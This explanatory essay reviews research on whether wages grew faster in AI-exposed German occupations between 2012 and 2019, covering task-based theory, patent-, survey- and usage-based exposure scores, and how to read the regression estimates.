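# Do wages grow faster in jobs exposed to AI, and does the answer depend on the skill a job requires?

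## What is being asked, and what does economic theory predict?

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) and pay usually score each occupation for AI exposure, meaning how far its tasks overlap with what AI can do. They often do this by comparing job descriptions with the text of patents. They then use pay records to check whether people in high-scoring occupations got larger pay rises than people in low-scoring ones. An occupation can score high even if nobody in it uses AI, and the same overlap could come from a tool that makes a worker more valuable or from one that makes her unnecessary.

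The first question is whether pay rises faster on average in exposed jobs. The second is whether the link between exposure and pay growth is positive at some skill levels and negative at others, which an average cannot show. If a given increase in exposure goes with 1 percent more wage growth on average, the effect could be 1 percent everywhere, or 3 percent more in half the jobs and 1 percent less in the other half. These two cases would raise quite different policy concerns.

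In *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation*, Özgul, Fregin and colleagues (2024) used the records of about three million German workers from 2012 to 2019 to study whether wages grow faster in jobs exposed to AI. They allowed the relationship to differ between four levels of required skill.

### Wage level, wage growth and the effect of AI

Jobs exposed to AI tend to pay well. In the German data, the average log daily wage is 4.64 in the most exposed quarter of the sample and 4.17 in the least exposed quarter, so typical daily pay is about 60 percent higher in the most exposed quarter. Some of that gap may come from longer working days, since the records give pay per day and not per hour. Higher pay in exposed jobs does not mean that wages grow faster in them.

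Wage growth is the change in the logarithm of pay between two dates. Economists use logarithms because small changes in them are approximately percentage changes, so 0.02 is about 2 percent. Workers with unusually high pay in the starting year tend to show lower growth afterwards, so Özgul and colleagues compare workers with the same baseline wage, the wage at the start of the period. Otherwise, the high pay of exposed jobs would tend to lower their measured growth.

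Measured wage growth can also depend on whether a study tracks occupations or individual workers. Suppose an occupation has two workers, one earning €2,000 a month and the other €4,000. If the lower-paid worker loses her job, the occupation's average pay goes from €3,000 to €4,000 even though nobody got a pay rise. Studies that follow individual workers avoid this problem, but they can only measure growth for people who have a wage at both the start and end of the period.

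The effect of AI on wages is a separate quantity, the difference between what workers earned and what the same workers would have earned had AI not arrived. Nobody can observe the second amount. Exposed occupations also differ from others in many ways besides exposure. For example, demand for software developers could have raised their pay in the 2010s with or without machine learning. *How Are Patented AI, Software and Robot Technologies Related to Wage Changes* (Fossen, Samaan and Sorgner, 2022), a study of US workers, therefore reports associations and describes only what a positive one "may indicate".

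The German study also assumes that workers in high-scoring jobs actually used AI more. Özgul and colleagues acknowledge this and add that AI had only begun to spread in Germany in those years. They conclude that their estimates are lower bounds, but that follows only if AI caused the difference in pay growth. The limited use of AI is an equally good reason to suspect that something else caused it.

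### Why exposure could move pay either way

Most economists in this area use a task framework that Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In this framework, production consists of tasks, and firms assign each task to the worker or machine that does it at the lowest cost. For example, a clerk who earns €30 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour costs €3 per invoice. If software costs €5 per invoice, the firm keeps the clerk on the task, but it switches to software once the price falls to €1.

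Three things can follow from a switch like that:

- **Displacement.** The clerks have lost a task. The same number of people now compete for a smaller set of tasks, which pushes their pay down.
- **Productivity.** Invoices have become cheaper to check, so the firm's costs fall and it can sell more. It then needs more of every task that people still do, which pushes pay up.
- **New tasks.** The technology may create work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines, such as integrating the software or handling the cases it rejects. This pushes pay up too.

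Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation can lower the demand for labour even while it raises productivity, because displacement can outweigh the productivity gain. New tasks always raise the demand for labour.

A newer statement of the framework, by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, makes the balance exact. The wage w of a group of workers is

w = (y / ℓ)^(1/λ) × A^(1 − 1/λ) × Γ^(1/λ)

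Here y is total output, ℓ is the number of workers in the group, and A is their general productivity. Γ (gamma) is the group's task share, roughly the portion of all tasks that it performs. The parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Hold ℓ and A fixed, take logarithms, and the change in the wage becomes

change in ln w = (1/λ) × (change in ln y + change in ln Γ)

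So a group's pay rises if output grows by more, in logarithms, than the group's task share shrinks. In a hypothetical example with λ at 0.5, automation cuts the clerks' task share by 10 percent. If it raises output by 4 percent, their wage falls by about 12 percent. If it raises output by 15 percent, their wage rises by about 7 percent. Workers who lost no tasks gain in both cases.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that even a tool that helps workers rather than replacing them can lower their wages, if it makes them faster at some of their existing tasks and customers do not want much more of the product. For example, a translator who finishes in half the time needs twice as many pages to stay as busy.

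They also estimate the framework's effects using 500 groups of US workers defined by education, gender, age, race and place of birth. Between 1980 and 2016, losing 10 percent of tasks to automation was associated with a 12 percent fall in a group's relative wage, and gaining 10 percent in new tasks was associated with an 8.5 percent rise. These figures describe older kinds of automation, such as robots and software, so they are evidence that the mechanism matters but not a forecast for AI.

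That result is relative, like those of nearly every study of exposure and pay, because a regression across groups compares workers with one another. If a technology makes the whole economy richer and raises everyone's pay by 5 percent, the gain appears in the intercept, the part of the equation common to all groups, and not in the comparison. AI could therefore raise every wage even if exposure had no link to wage growth across jobs. Workers who lose tasks also compete for the tasks of others and lower pay in jobs the technology doesn't directly affect, which Acemoglu and colleagues call ripple effects. The measured gap between exposed and unexposed jobs then understates the loss to exposed workers, because pay in the comparison group has fallen too.

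Under this framework, AI exposure could therefore raise or lower wages. An overlap score does not separate tasks that AI will take over from tasks that it will speed up, and it does not count new tasks. Fossen and colleagues suggest that a positive link between exposure and wages may mean that productivity gains and new tasks have outweighed displacement. That reading is reasonable, but the regression estimates only the net result of these effects, and only if AI causes the link.

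### Two theories about who gains

Two older theories make more definite predictions about which workers should do well. Both are about technology in general, and researchers have applied them to AI.

Skill-biased technical change is the theory that new technology raises the productivity and pay of more skilled workers most. *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*, Equitable Growth's summary of a history of these ideas by the economist David Autor, describes a race between technology, which keeps raising the demand for educated workers, and education, which raises their supply. The pay gap between more and less educated workers widens when supply falls behind. This account fits the rise in the US college premium during the 20th century. It explains the fall in pay among Americans without degrees less well because, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, in the standard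 version of the theory, making skilled workers more productive always raises the real wages of the less skilled too, just by less.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the slope, the extra wage growth associated with more exposure, increases with the skill a job requires. Özgul and colleagues test the prediction in this form. The theory does not determine whether the slope changes sign, or at what skill level. If AI only helps workers, and helps the more skilled more, the slope is positive at every skill level and steepest in the most demanding jobs. If AI also replaces people in simple work, the slope is negative in the least skilled jobs and positive in the most skilled. A slope that is positive in the least skilled jobs and negative in the most skilled would contradict the theory.

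The theory of routine-biased technical change starts from the tasks workers do. As Acemoglu and colleagues recount, Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers can cheaply do any task that someone can write down as step-by-step instructions. That includes much clerical work and repetitive factory work. Computers also help people who solve problems and communicate complex matters for a living, by supplying their routine inputs faster and at lower cost. They can do little of the manual work that is not routine, such as cleaning or care, and help little with it. The theory became popular because it explains why middle-wage jobs shrank relative to both better-paid and worse-paid ones, which the education race does not.

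The prediction here is that the slope is higher in non-routine, non-manual jobs than in routine ones. The implication for skill levels is less clear. Many routine jobs pay wages near the middle of the distribution, so the slope might be weakest at a middle skill level and stronger at the top. But a job's required skill is distinct from its routineness, so a proper test has to sort jobs by routineness directly. Özgul and colleagues do this in addition to comparing jobs by skill.

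Neither prediction necessarily holds for AI. The routine-biased theory assumes that machines need explicit instructions, but machine-learning systems learn from examples, so they may be able to do non-routine work that no one could have programmed. Autor himself calls the present an era of uncertainty and thinks economists will need new frameworks. The predictions of some newer frameworks depend on how much expertise a job needs and how much of that expertise is tacit, or hard to put into words.

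### What "required skill" means in Germany

The German classification of occupations gives each occupation a five-digit code. The first four digits describe the field of work, and the fifth gives the requirement level, a measure of skill from 1 to 4. *The German Classification of Occupations 2010* (Paulus and Matthes, 2013) describes the training that each level normally requires and illustrates the scale with jobs in health care and gardening.

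| Level | Training normally required | Health care | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unskilled and semi-skilled | None, or one year of vocational training | Nursing helper | Gardening helper |
| 2. Skilled | At least two years of vocational training | Nurse | Gardener |
| 3. Complex | Master craftsman's or technician's certificate, or a bachelor's degree | Specialist nurse | Landscape technician |
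| 4. Highly complex | University studies of at least four years | General practitioner | Landscape engineer |

Levels 2 and 3 are officially named "specialist activities" and "complex specialist activities", but Özgul and colleagues call them "skilled" and "complex".

The scale groups unskilled and semi-skilled jobs into a single level, so a job that needs no training gets the same code as one that takes a year of training. A study that relies on this scale cannot show whether the link between AI exposure and pay growth differs between the two.

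The level also depends on the job itself, and Paulus and Matthes state that the formal qualification of the person doing it is irrelevant. A physicist who drives a delivery van works at a low level, and a nurse who learned the trade over many years on the ward works at level 2 whatever certificates she holds. Supervisors belong to level 3 and executives to level 4. "Highly complex" jobs therefore include those of executives as well as doctors and engineers, and there is no particular reason to expect AI to affect them all alike.

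### How to read the estimates

Nearly all the evidence consists of regression coefficients, and the answer to the question about skill depends on one kind, the interaction term. An invented example shows how it works.

Suppose the slope of wage growth against AI exposure is +0.03 among shop jobs and −0.01 among office jobs. Researchers usually measure exposure in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual spread of scores across occupations. Wage growth is then about 3 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of exposure among shop jobs, and about 1 percentage point lower among office jobs.

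One equation can hold both slopes. Let E be exposure, with 0 as the average, and let D be 1 for office jobs and 0 for shop jobs. Then

wage growth = 0.06 + 0.03 × E + 0.05 × D − 0.04 × (E × D)

For shop jobs D is 0, the last two terms vanish, and the slope is 0.03. For office jobs D is 1, so the slope is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. The product E × D is the interaction term, and its coefficient of −0.04 is the difference between the two slopes. The predicted wage growth looks like this:

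| | Average exposure | One standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Shop jobs | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Office jobs | 0.11 | 0.10 |

People often misread such equations. The coefficient on E alone, 0.03, is the slope for shop jobs, the reference group, not an average over all jobs. The coefficient on D, 0.05, is the gap in wage growth between the two groups at average exposure, and doesn't measure how growth varies with exposure to AI. The slope for office jobs is the sum of the coefficient on E and the interaction coefficient, so a negative interaction does not by itself mean that exposure goes with slower wage growth in office jobs. If the interaction coefficient had been −0.02, the office slope would have been +0.01, smaller than the shop slope but still positive.

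Each coefficient comes with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. Researchers commonly treat values within two standard errors of the estimate as consistent with the data. If the shop slope of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.01, that range runs from about 0.01 to 0.05. Because the range excludes zero, researchers call the estimate statistically significant.

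If the office slope also has a standard error of 0.01, values from −0.03 to +0.01 fit, so the slope could well be zero or slightly positive. The difference between the slopes, −0.04, has a standard error of about 0.014 if the two estimates are independent (the square root of 0.01² + 0.01²), which puts it nearly three standard errors from zero. One can therefore be fairly sure that the slopes differ without knowing whether the office slope is negative. It is much easier to find evidence that a link weakens with skill than evidence that it changes sign. Published tables often make this harder to see because they give a standard error for the interaction term, which is the difference between the slopes, but not for the sum that gives the office slope.

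The number of workers can also be misleading. Exposure varies between occupations, so a million workers in one occupation all have the same score and add little information about the effect of exposure. Özgul and colleagues account for this by clustering their standard errors by occupation, which treats workers in the same occupation as providing partly overlapping information. The German classification has 1,286 occupations at its most detailed level, and that number is a better guide than three million workers to how much the data can show.

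Their equation for skill has the same form as the invented one, but with four groups instead of two. Unskilled and semi-skilled jobs are the reference group, so the coefficient on exposure alone is the slope for those jobs. The coefficients on three interaction terms show how much the slopes for skilled, complex and highly complex jobs differ from that slope.

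## How is a job's exposure to AI measured, and which jobs score high?

Economists score exposure, the variable E in such an equation, in several ways. Some compare job descriptions with patents, some ask people to judge what AI can do, and some count what people type into a chatbot. Most of them start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation and the abilities and activities it involves. Better-paid and better-educated workers generally score as more exposed, but which of those workers score high depends on the measure, and that matters a good deal for studies of pay.

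### Scores built from patents

Özgul and colleagues use a score that the economist Michael Webb published in 2020. Webb reasoned that a patent describes what an invention can do, so it should be relevant to jobs whose descriptions contain the same actions. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he used a language-processing program to compile 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents.

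Fossen and colleagues explain the method with agriculture technicians, whose tasks in O\*NET include "Document and maintain records of precision agriculture information". The calculation has three steps:

1. A program extracts the pair (maintain, records) from the task.
2. It looks for the same pair in the AI patents. The more common the pair is among them, the higher the task's score.
3. Webb averages the scores of all the occupation's tasks. Tasks that are more frequent, important and relevant in O\*NET get more weight, and the weights add up to one.

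Suppose the pair (maintain, records) makes up 12 of every 10,000 pairs in the AI patents. The technician has one other task, and its pair makes up 2 of every 10,000. If record-keeping has a weight of 0.3 and the other task 0.7, the occupation's score is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5 per 10,000. (These numbers are invented, and real occupations have many more tasks.)

Webb made two more scores in the same way, one from patents for industrial robots and one from patents for software. Software here means programs whose every action a person specified in advance, and AI means machine learning. Separate scores let researchers compare jobs that differ in AI exposure but have the same exposure to robots and software.

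The raw score has no natural unit, so researchers convert it, though not always in the same way. Özgul and colleagues rank occupations by percentile from 0 to 100, then express the percentiles in standard deviations. Because a percentile is only a rank, the top occupation would get 100 even if its overlap with the patents were small. Özgul and colleagues instead write that a score of 100 would mean that all of an occupation's tasks consist of capabilities in the patents.

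Ranking also compresses the top of the scale. Evenly spaced ranks from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29 points, so no occupation can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Brookings apparently standardised Webb's scores without ranking them first. VentureBeat's *Brookings AI will heavily affect tech and white collar jobs* reports Brookings scores of +3.03 for market research analysts, −0.79 for dental assistants and −1.37 for cooks. A difference of one standard deviation in exposure can therefore mean quite different gaps between jobs in two studies that use the same patents.

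A verb-noun pair carries little context. A farm technician and a hospital clerk both maintain records, so both tasks get the same score even if the patents concern only medical files. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, point out that word matching also fails to distinguish a data bank from a financial bank. They replaced the word pairs with a language model that turns each task description and each patent's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each task, they found the most similar of 24,758 AI patents filed between 2015 and 2022 and counted the task as affected if the similarity passed a high threshold. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that pass.

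Cardiovascular technologists score highest, at 0.64, because 16 of their 25 tasks are affected. Sound engineering technicians, nuclear medicine technologists and air traffic controllers come next, and machinists and radiologists both score 0.41. Pile driver operators and floor sanders score near the bottom, as one might expect, but so do insurance underwriters, brokerage clerks and proofreaders. Some of the matches between tasks and patents are still strange. For operators of computer-controlled machine tools, the closest match pairs the task of changing a machine's program with a patent for recording network settings in a blockchain ledger.

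Lábaj, Oleš and Procházka (2024), in *Impact of Robots and Artificial Intelligence on Labor and Skill Demand*, built a similar score for Britain by counting the AI patents whose text closely resembles each occupation's description. They interpret the score as exposure to automation and expect this exposure to lower the demand for labour. Fossen and colleagues cautiously interpret Webb's AI score as a sign that AI transforms jobs without replacing the people in them. Neither interpretation follows from the text matching itself. Lábaj and colleagues also cite work by David Autor and co-authors, who measured exposure to automation separately from exposure to augmentation, meaning technology that helps workers. The two were positively correlated across occupations, so a score meant to measure one will partly measure the other.

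### Scores built from people's judgments

Felten, Raj and Seamans base their exposure score on the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. Survey respondents judged how closely ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, speech recognition and language modelling, relate to each of 52 abilities in O\*NET. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on the abilities most closely related to these applications.

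Abilities are a coarse unit, though. Septiandri and colleagues cite "information ordering", which covers both designing a database and putting files in alphabetical order. A score built on abilities treats the two tasks alike wherever an occupation needs them equally.

The original score also doesn't change as AI improves. Septiandri and colleagues note that language models could do little to help or harm a copywriter in 2010. *Artificial Intelligence, Tasks, Skills and Wages* (Engberg, Koch and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that changes over time, the Dynamic Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure index. It takes the best results that AI research papers report in each subfield and links the progress to abilities such as reasoning, vision and manual dexterity. If image recognition improves faster than language modelling in a given year, exposure rises more for jobs that depend on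 vision than for jobs that depend on reading.

When an exposure score changes over time, researchers can test whether a worker's pay rises more in the years when her occupation's exposure rises more. A fixed score only lets them compare people in different occupations, who differ in many other ways. The timing of a changing score is a weakness, however, because progress on a research benchmark may take years to reach an office or a factory, and the delay probably differs between jobs.

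A third approach measures how well a task suits machine learning. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had paid online workers rate 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations. Özgul and colleagues list the criteria, which favour tasks with well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of digital data, clear feedback and some tolerance for error. Tasks score lower if they need dexterity, an explanation of each decision or a long chain of reasoning. The criterion about long reasoning is outdated because current models can reason through long problems, so the score is best read as a description of machine learning in the 2010s.

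Economists also use the spread of these ratings within an occupation. Two jobs can both average 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, even if every task in one scores 3 while half the tasks in the other score 1 and half score 5. In the second job, a machine could take over half the work and leave the worker the rest. Fossen and colleagues describe the average rating as a measure of technology that destroys jobs and the spread as a measure of technology that transforms them. These scores are not interchangeable. Fossen and colleagues report that in earlier work on US pay, jobs with high average ratings had slower wage growth, while a wide spread and a high Felten score both went with better outcomes.

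*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, rates tasks by whether access to a language model would at least halve the time they take, with no loss of quality. Both people and GPT-4 made the ratings. Tasks that need extra software built on top of the model form a separate category. Better-paid jobs tend to score higher, particularly those that involve a lot of writing or programming.

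*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) describes a simpler set of ratings that the Pew Research Center made in 2023. Pew's researchers used their collective judgment to rate the exposure of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities as high, medium or low, and weighted the activities by their importance in each occupation. About 27 percent of workers with at least a bachelor's degree worked in occupations that Pew labelled highly exposed, compared with about 3 percent of those who had not finished high school.

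### Scores built from records of use

Exposure can also be measured by what people use AI for, rather than by estimates of what AI could do. In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic matched conversations with its chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks and published each task's share of the total. Modifying existing software to fix errors or improve it made up 2.68 percent of the total. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns weighted each task's share by how often workers in an occupation perform the task, then added up the weighted shares for each occupation.

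The results differ from Pew's guesses in places. Pew had rated operating vehicles and equipment as highly exposed, but no conversations with Claude matched that activity. Thinking creatively, which Pew had also rated as highly exposed, was the most common activity, at about 15 percent of conversations.

Anthropic's data also separate two kinds of use, automation and augmentation, for about 3,400 tasks. In automation, the user hands over the whole task, or the chatbot keeps working on it in response to feedback from its surroundings. In augmentation, the user works with the chatbot, for example to check a draft or learn something. This distinction is closer to what economic theory requires than a measure of overlap is, although someone who delegates a task to a chatbot may keep her job and get more done.

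Shares of use are also an imperfect measure of exposure. College teaching accounts for 20 percent of the queries, but that total combines 37 detailed occupations, whose individual shares range from 0.3 percent for computer science teachers to 1.2 percent for teachers of English. A large occupation can have a large share even if its workers rarely use AI. The data link a conversation to a task, not to the user's job, so a student's question about a novel could well count towards the exposure of literature teachers. Claude's users are not a random sample of workers either.

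*How frontier technologies are reshaping jobs in Germany*, from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, presents an index of the technology skills that workers in Germany currently use in each occupation. Sabrina Genz, Terry Gregory and Florian Lehmer, who created the index, find that AI skills are spreading across occupations but that manual and ordinary digital skills still dominate.

### Which jobs score high?

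In the German data, Webb's score for exposure to robots falls steeply as wages rise. His score for software is highest in the middle of the wage distribution, while his score for AI rises with wages and is highest at the top.

AI exposure increases with the skill a job requires, from unskilled to highly complex jobs, while exposure to robots and to software decreases. Among broad occupational groups, AI exposure is highest in IT and manufacturing. It is low in trade, sales and tourism, and in business organisation, law and administration.

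Özgul and colleagues also describe the workers at the two ends of the AI scale:

| | Least exposed quarter | Most exposed quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 44% | 77% |
| University degree | 14% | 27% |
| Main tasks: analytical, non-routine | 16% | 34% |
| Main tasks: interactive, non-routine | 17% | 2% |
| Main tasks: cognitive, routine | 30% | 27% |
| Main tasks: manual, routine | 11% | 24% |
| Main tasks: manual, non-routine | 27% | 13% |

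About a third of the most exposed workers do analytical work such as planning and supervision, but almost a quarter do routine manual work such as operating machines, so the most exposed workers are not simply the most educated. Hardly any do interactive work such as marketing or advising clients.

Özgul and colleagues conclude that manual tasks are less exposed to AI than non-manual tasks, but the table gives this little support. Routine and non-routine manual jobs together make up 38 percent of the least exposed quarter and 37 percent of the most exposed. Within manual work, the exposed jobs are mostly the routine ones.

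Exposure also rises with pay or education on other scores. In Britain, Lábaj and colleagues find that AI exposure rises steadily with income and is highest among graduates, while exposure to robots is highest among people who did not finish secondary school. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns find that US workers with degrees and high pay are the most exposed when exposure is measured by observed use. Exposure does not always keep rising with education, since the score of Septiandri and colleagues peaks among jobs that require a two-year college degree or a bachelor's degree. But the overall pattern is roughly the same across two countries and several methods, and I don't expect another score to overturn it.

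The scores disagree much more about which kinds of work are exposed. Men are more exposed than women at every level of education under the British patent score, and they make up most of the top quarter in Germany. Women are more exposed when the measure is observed AI use in the United States, as they are in Pew's ratings, although the gap nearly disappears among the highly educated.

| Score | High | Low |
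|---|---|---|
| Webb's patent score in Germany | IT, manufacturing | Sales, tourism, business services, law |
| Patent score of Septiandri and colleagues | Medical technologists, air traffic controllers, machinists | Building trades, underwriters, brokerage clerks, proofreaders |
| Conversations with Claude | College teaching, creative thinking, software | Operating vehicles and equipment |

A job's exposure can differ from the average for its broad group. Özgul and colleagues find low average exposure in German business services, but market research analysts have one of the higher scores in Brookings' version of Webb's measure.

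### Why patents and chatbots give different rankings

The kinds of inventions people patent probably explain part of this pattern. An inventor who uses machine learning to steer a cutting tool, read a heart scan or control a power grid has a specific technical device to patent, and the patent's description will resemble the tasks of a machinist, a radiologist or a grid operator. Drafting contracts and answering customers' letters lead to fewer such inventions. A general language model can do both without a separate patent for either, so a count of patents hardly captures its effect on lawyers and clerks.

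A score also depends on when it was made. Webb published his in 2020, before chatbots were widely used, and the machine learning in the patents he analysed was often for recognising images, detecting faults and making predictions. Proofreaders rank near the bottom even in the newer patent score, which covers patents only up to 2022, yet checking a text for errors is one of the easiest tasks to give a chatbot.

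Chatbot records include only work that someone can describe in a message, so they omit uses such as a machine-learning system that inspects parts on an assembly line. A patent score is therefore a better choice for studying German wages between 2012 and 2019, when language models had little to do with work, but it is a poor guide to who has used AI since 2023.

Özgul and colleagues cite studies of job advertisements in the United States and Germany that found higher demand for AI skills where exposure scores are higher. This is some evidence that the scores track actual adoption of AI, but advertisements for AI skills often seek someone to build or run AI systems, and most workers who use AI at work do neither.

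### What a wage study may pick up instead

The German workers most exposed to AI are more likely to be men and graduates. Many work with machines or computers, and they tend to work in larger firms. Any of these traits could be linked to faster wage growth for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

The measured link between AI exposure and wage growth can depend on which exposure score is used. Suppose employers raise engineers' pay by 10 percent because of a shortage, teachers get 5 percent, and AI plays no part in either raise. If engineers scored high and teachers low on a patent score, exposure would be positively linked to wage growth. If both scored high on a chatbot score, there would be little or no link.

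Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing workers with the same education and gender, in the same industry and the same broad group of occupations. Controlling for Webb's robot and software scores also helps separate the effect of AI from that of older technology. But all three scores come from the same task descriptions, and a task like keeping records can match patents for both AI and ordinary software. The estimate for AI then depends on the jobs where the scores differ, which may not be typical of exposed jobs.

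Slopes are also hard to compare across skill levels. High exposure is rarer among unskilled jobs than among highly complex ones, so the slope for unskilled workers depends on fewer exposed occupations. Those occupations also likely involve different work. In Germany, an exposed unskilled worker probably assists at a machine, while an exposed worker at the highest level may well be an engineer or a software specialist. If the slopes for the two levels differ, the required skill could be the reason, but so could the fact that the workers do unrelated jobs and "exposure" refers to a different technology in each case.

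### Translating US scores into German jobs

Webb scored American occupations, but German pay records use German occupation codes, so Özgul and colleagues translate the scores with a crosswalk by Heß and co-authors (2023), a table that matches occupations between the two systems. Such tables rarely match codes one to one. If a German occupation corresponds to two US occupations with exposure percentiles of 80 and 20, a simple average gives it 50. That score is about 30 points too low if nearly all the Germans in the occupation do the work that scored 80.

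Studies within one country lose detail as well. Fossen and colleagues averaged Webb's scores across detailed US occupations, weighted by employment, to fit the 435 occupations in their wage survey. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns fit 708 occupations into 415. Lábaj and colleagues considered the match between US and British codes too ambiguous to use, so they built their score from British task descriptions, which are less detailed than O\*NET's. They still had to match two editions of the British classification. They dropped the occupations without a clear match, which made up about a tenth of the cases.

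Random errors of this sort usually bias an estimated slope towards zero, so they are more likely to hide a real link than to create a false one. Errors that vary systematically with skill are more worrying. The last digit of a German occupation code distinguishes a gardening helper from a trained gardener, but US codes have no such digit, and the single US occupation of landscaping and groundskeeping workers could cover both. Wherever a crosswalk gives two German skill levels the same US score, it hides any real difference in exposure between them.

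A crosswalk also relies on Germans doing the same tasks as their American counterparts, and on those tasks staying the same. Engberg and colleagues show how quickly tasks can change, using surveys that each covered about 20,000 German workers. Between 2006 and 2018, the share of blue-collar workers who said they organise, plan or prepare work for others rose by close to 20 percent, although the average number of tasks per worker hardly changed. A score based on a fixed list of American tasks misses such changes, some of which may be responses to new technology.

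## Did German wages grow faster in exposed jobs between 2012 and 2019?

On average, German wages grew modestly faster in jobs more exposed to AI. Özgül and colleagues find that workers whose occupation scored one standard deviation higher for AI exposure in 2012 had about 2.3 percentage points more wage growth over the next seven years than otherwise similar workers. The link is positive in all five versions of their main equation, but it is much less clear whether AI caused it.

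### The pay records

The data come from the Integrated Employment Biographies, a register that Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) builds from social security records. Employers must report each employee's occupation and pay, so the data do not rely on workers' memories. Özgül and colleagues use a random 25 percent sample. For each year, they keep the job each worker held on 30 June, or the longest-running one if there were several. They start in 2012 because Germany had new occupation codes and AI patenting took off after that year, and they stop in 2019 to exclude the pandemic.

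The register excludes civil servants and self-employed people, so it leaves out most schoolteachers, police officers and judges, as well as doctors and lawyers with their own practices. According to the table notes, the sample includes only full-time workers, but the equation has a term for part-time work, so the sample may include some part-timers.

The simplest regression covers 3,358,470 workers and the fullest 3,221,085. Germany had about 19.6 million full-time workers at the end of 2012, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Niedriglöhne in Deutschland* (2024), a government answer to questions from members of parliament. A quarter of that is 4.9 million, so roughly three in ten of the workers one might expect are missing. The estimates cover only people who still had a job in the register in 2019, and many of the missing workers had probably retired or had no such job by then.

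The data do not show exactly how much the best-paid workers earn. Employers report pay only up to the limit on which they owe pension contributions, and roughly the top tenth of full-time workers earn more than that. Even official statistics show only that the top tenth began above €4,800 a month in 2012 and above €6,150 in 2019. Drechsler and Ludsteck's *Imputation strategies for rightcensored wages in longitudinal datasets* calls imputation, which means filling in plausible values, the most flexible solution. Özgül and colleagues follow the imputation procedure in Dauth and Eppelsheimer's *Preparing the sample of integrated labour market biographies (SIAB) for scientific analysis* (2020). They use a Tobit regression to estimate how pay depends on education, region and other traits, treating a capped wage as a minimum. They then replace the cap with an estimate of what such a worker earned.

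Measured wage growth for these workers is partly growth in predicted wages. If the prediction ignores AI exposure, it will show much the same growth for exposed and unexposed workers with the same education, which pulls the slope towards zero. Exposed workers are more likely to have predicted wages, because AI exposure is highest in the best-paid jobs.

The researchers also convert all wages to 2015 prices and drop the top and bottom 1 percent. The price adjustment lowers everyone's wage growth by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison between jobs.

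The study is a preprint from April 2024, and IAB's catalogue still listed only that version in September 2026. It belongs to *ai:conomics*, a research programme that the German labour ministry funds. The programme's page at ROA, Maastricht University's research centre for education and the labour market, shows no later version among its recent publications either. The preprint has a few small errors that a journal would probably have caught. For example, one passage calls the outcome an hourly wage, while the equation and tables use daily wages.

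### The equation

For each worker, the main equation is

wage growth = α + β × E + γ × x + δ × z + region + industry + occupation group + ε

The terms mean the following:

- Wage growth is the logarithm of the worker's daily wage in 2019 minus its logarithm in 2012.
- E is Webb's AI score for the five-digit occupation she had in 2012, in standard deviations.
- β is the slope, the number that answers the question.
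- x stands for her own traits: baseline wage, education, gender, age, age squared and part-time work. The robot and software scores of her occupation belong here too.
- z stands for her firm's size and how well it pays.
- Region, industry and occupation group are fixed effects, so the equation compares workers within the same region, industry and group.
- α is the intercept, and ε is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

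A firm can have high average wages because it employs many engineers, so economists measure how well it pays by following people who change employers. If workers who move from firm A to firm B typically gain 10 percent, and those who move the other way lose 10 percent, then firm B pays about 10 percent more than firm A for the same person. These premiums are called AKM effects, after the economists Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis. The ones in this study cover 2010 to 2017, so if AI had already led some firms to pay more, controlling for the premiums could remove part of the effect being studied.

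E stays at its 2012 value even if the worker later changes occupation. If a machine operator becomes a manager in 2016, her higher salary counts as wage growth for machine operators. The slope therefore includes wage gains from promotions and moves to better occupations, as well as pay rises within exposed jobs.

### The average result

Özgül and colleagues estimate the equation five times, mostly by adding controls:

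| Column | Controls it adds | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline wage only | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Education, gender, age, part-time work, firm size | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 3 | Firm's pay premium, robot and software scores | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 4 | Region, industry, and whether the job is in sales or administration | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| 5 | Broad occupation group, in place of the sales and administration term | 0.023 | 0.003 |

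The slope halves between the first two columns, so about half of the raw link between exposure and wage growth reflects who works in exposed jobs and how large their firms are. Exposed workers are more often men and graduates, and these groups had faster wage growth anyway.

The advantage then recovers in column 3, probably because that column adds the robot and software scores, which are both associated with slower wage growth. If, among workers with similar pay and education, jobs with a high AI score also tend to score high on one of the others, then leaving those scores out makes the estimate for AI exposure too low. Column 2 still comes closer to the actual difference between exposed and unexposed jobs, which includes the effects of any older technology they use, and there the advantage is only about 1 percent.

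Column 4 compares workers within the same region and detailed industry. This matters because industry-wide collective agreements set much of German pay. If the metalworkers' union wins a large rise, pay goes up for both exposed and unexposed workers, but manufacturing has more of the exposed ones. Without the industry control, the rise would look like an effect of exposure.

Column 5 makes the strictest comparison, between occupations in the same broad group, such as nurses, doctors and laboratory technicians in the medical group. The slope barely changes and its standard error falls to 0.003, so values between about 0.017 and 0.029 fit the data. Differences between whole fields, such as a boom in IT, cannot explain this estimate, but a shortage of particular specialists within a field could.

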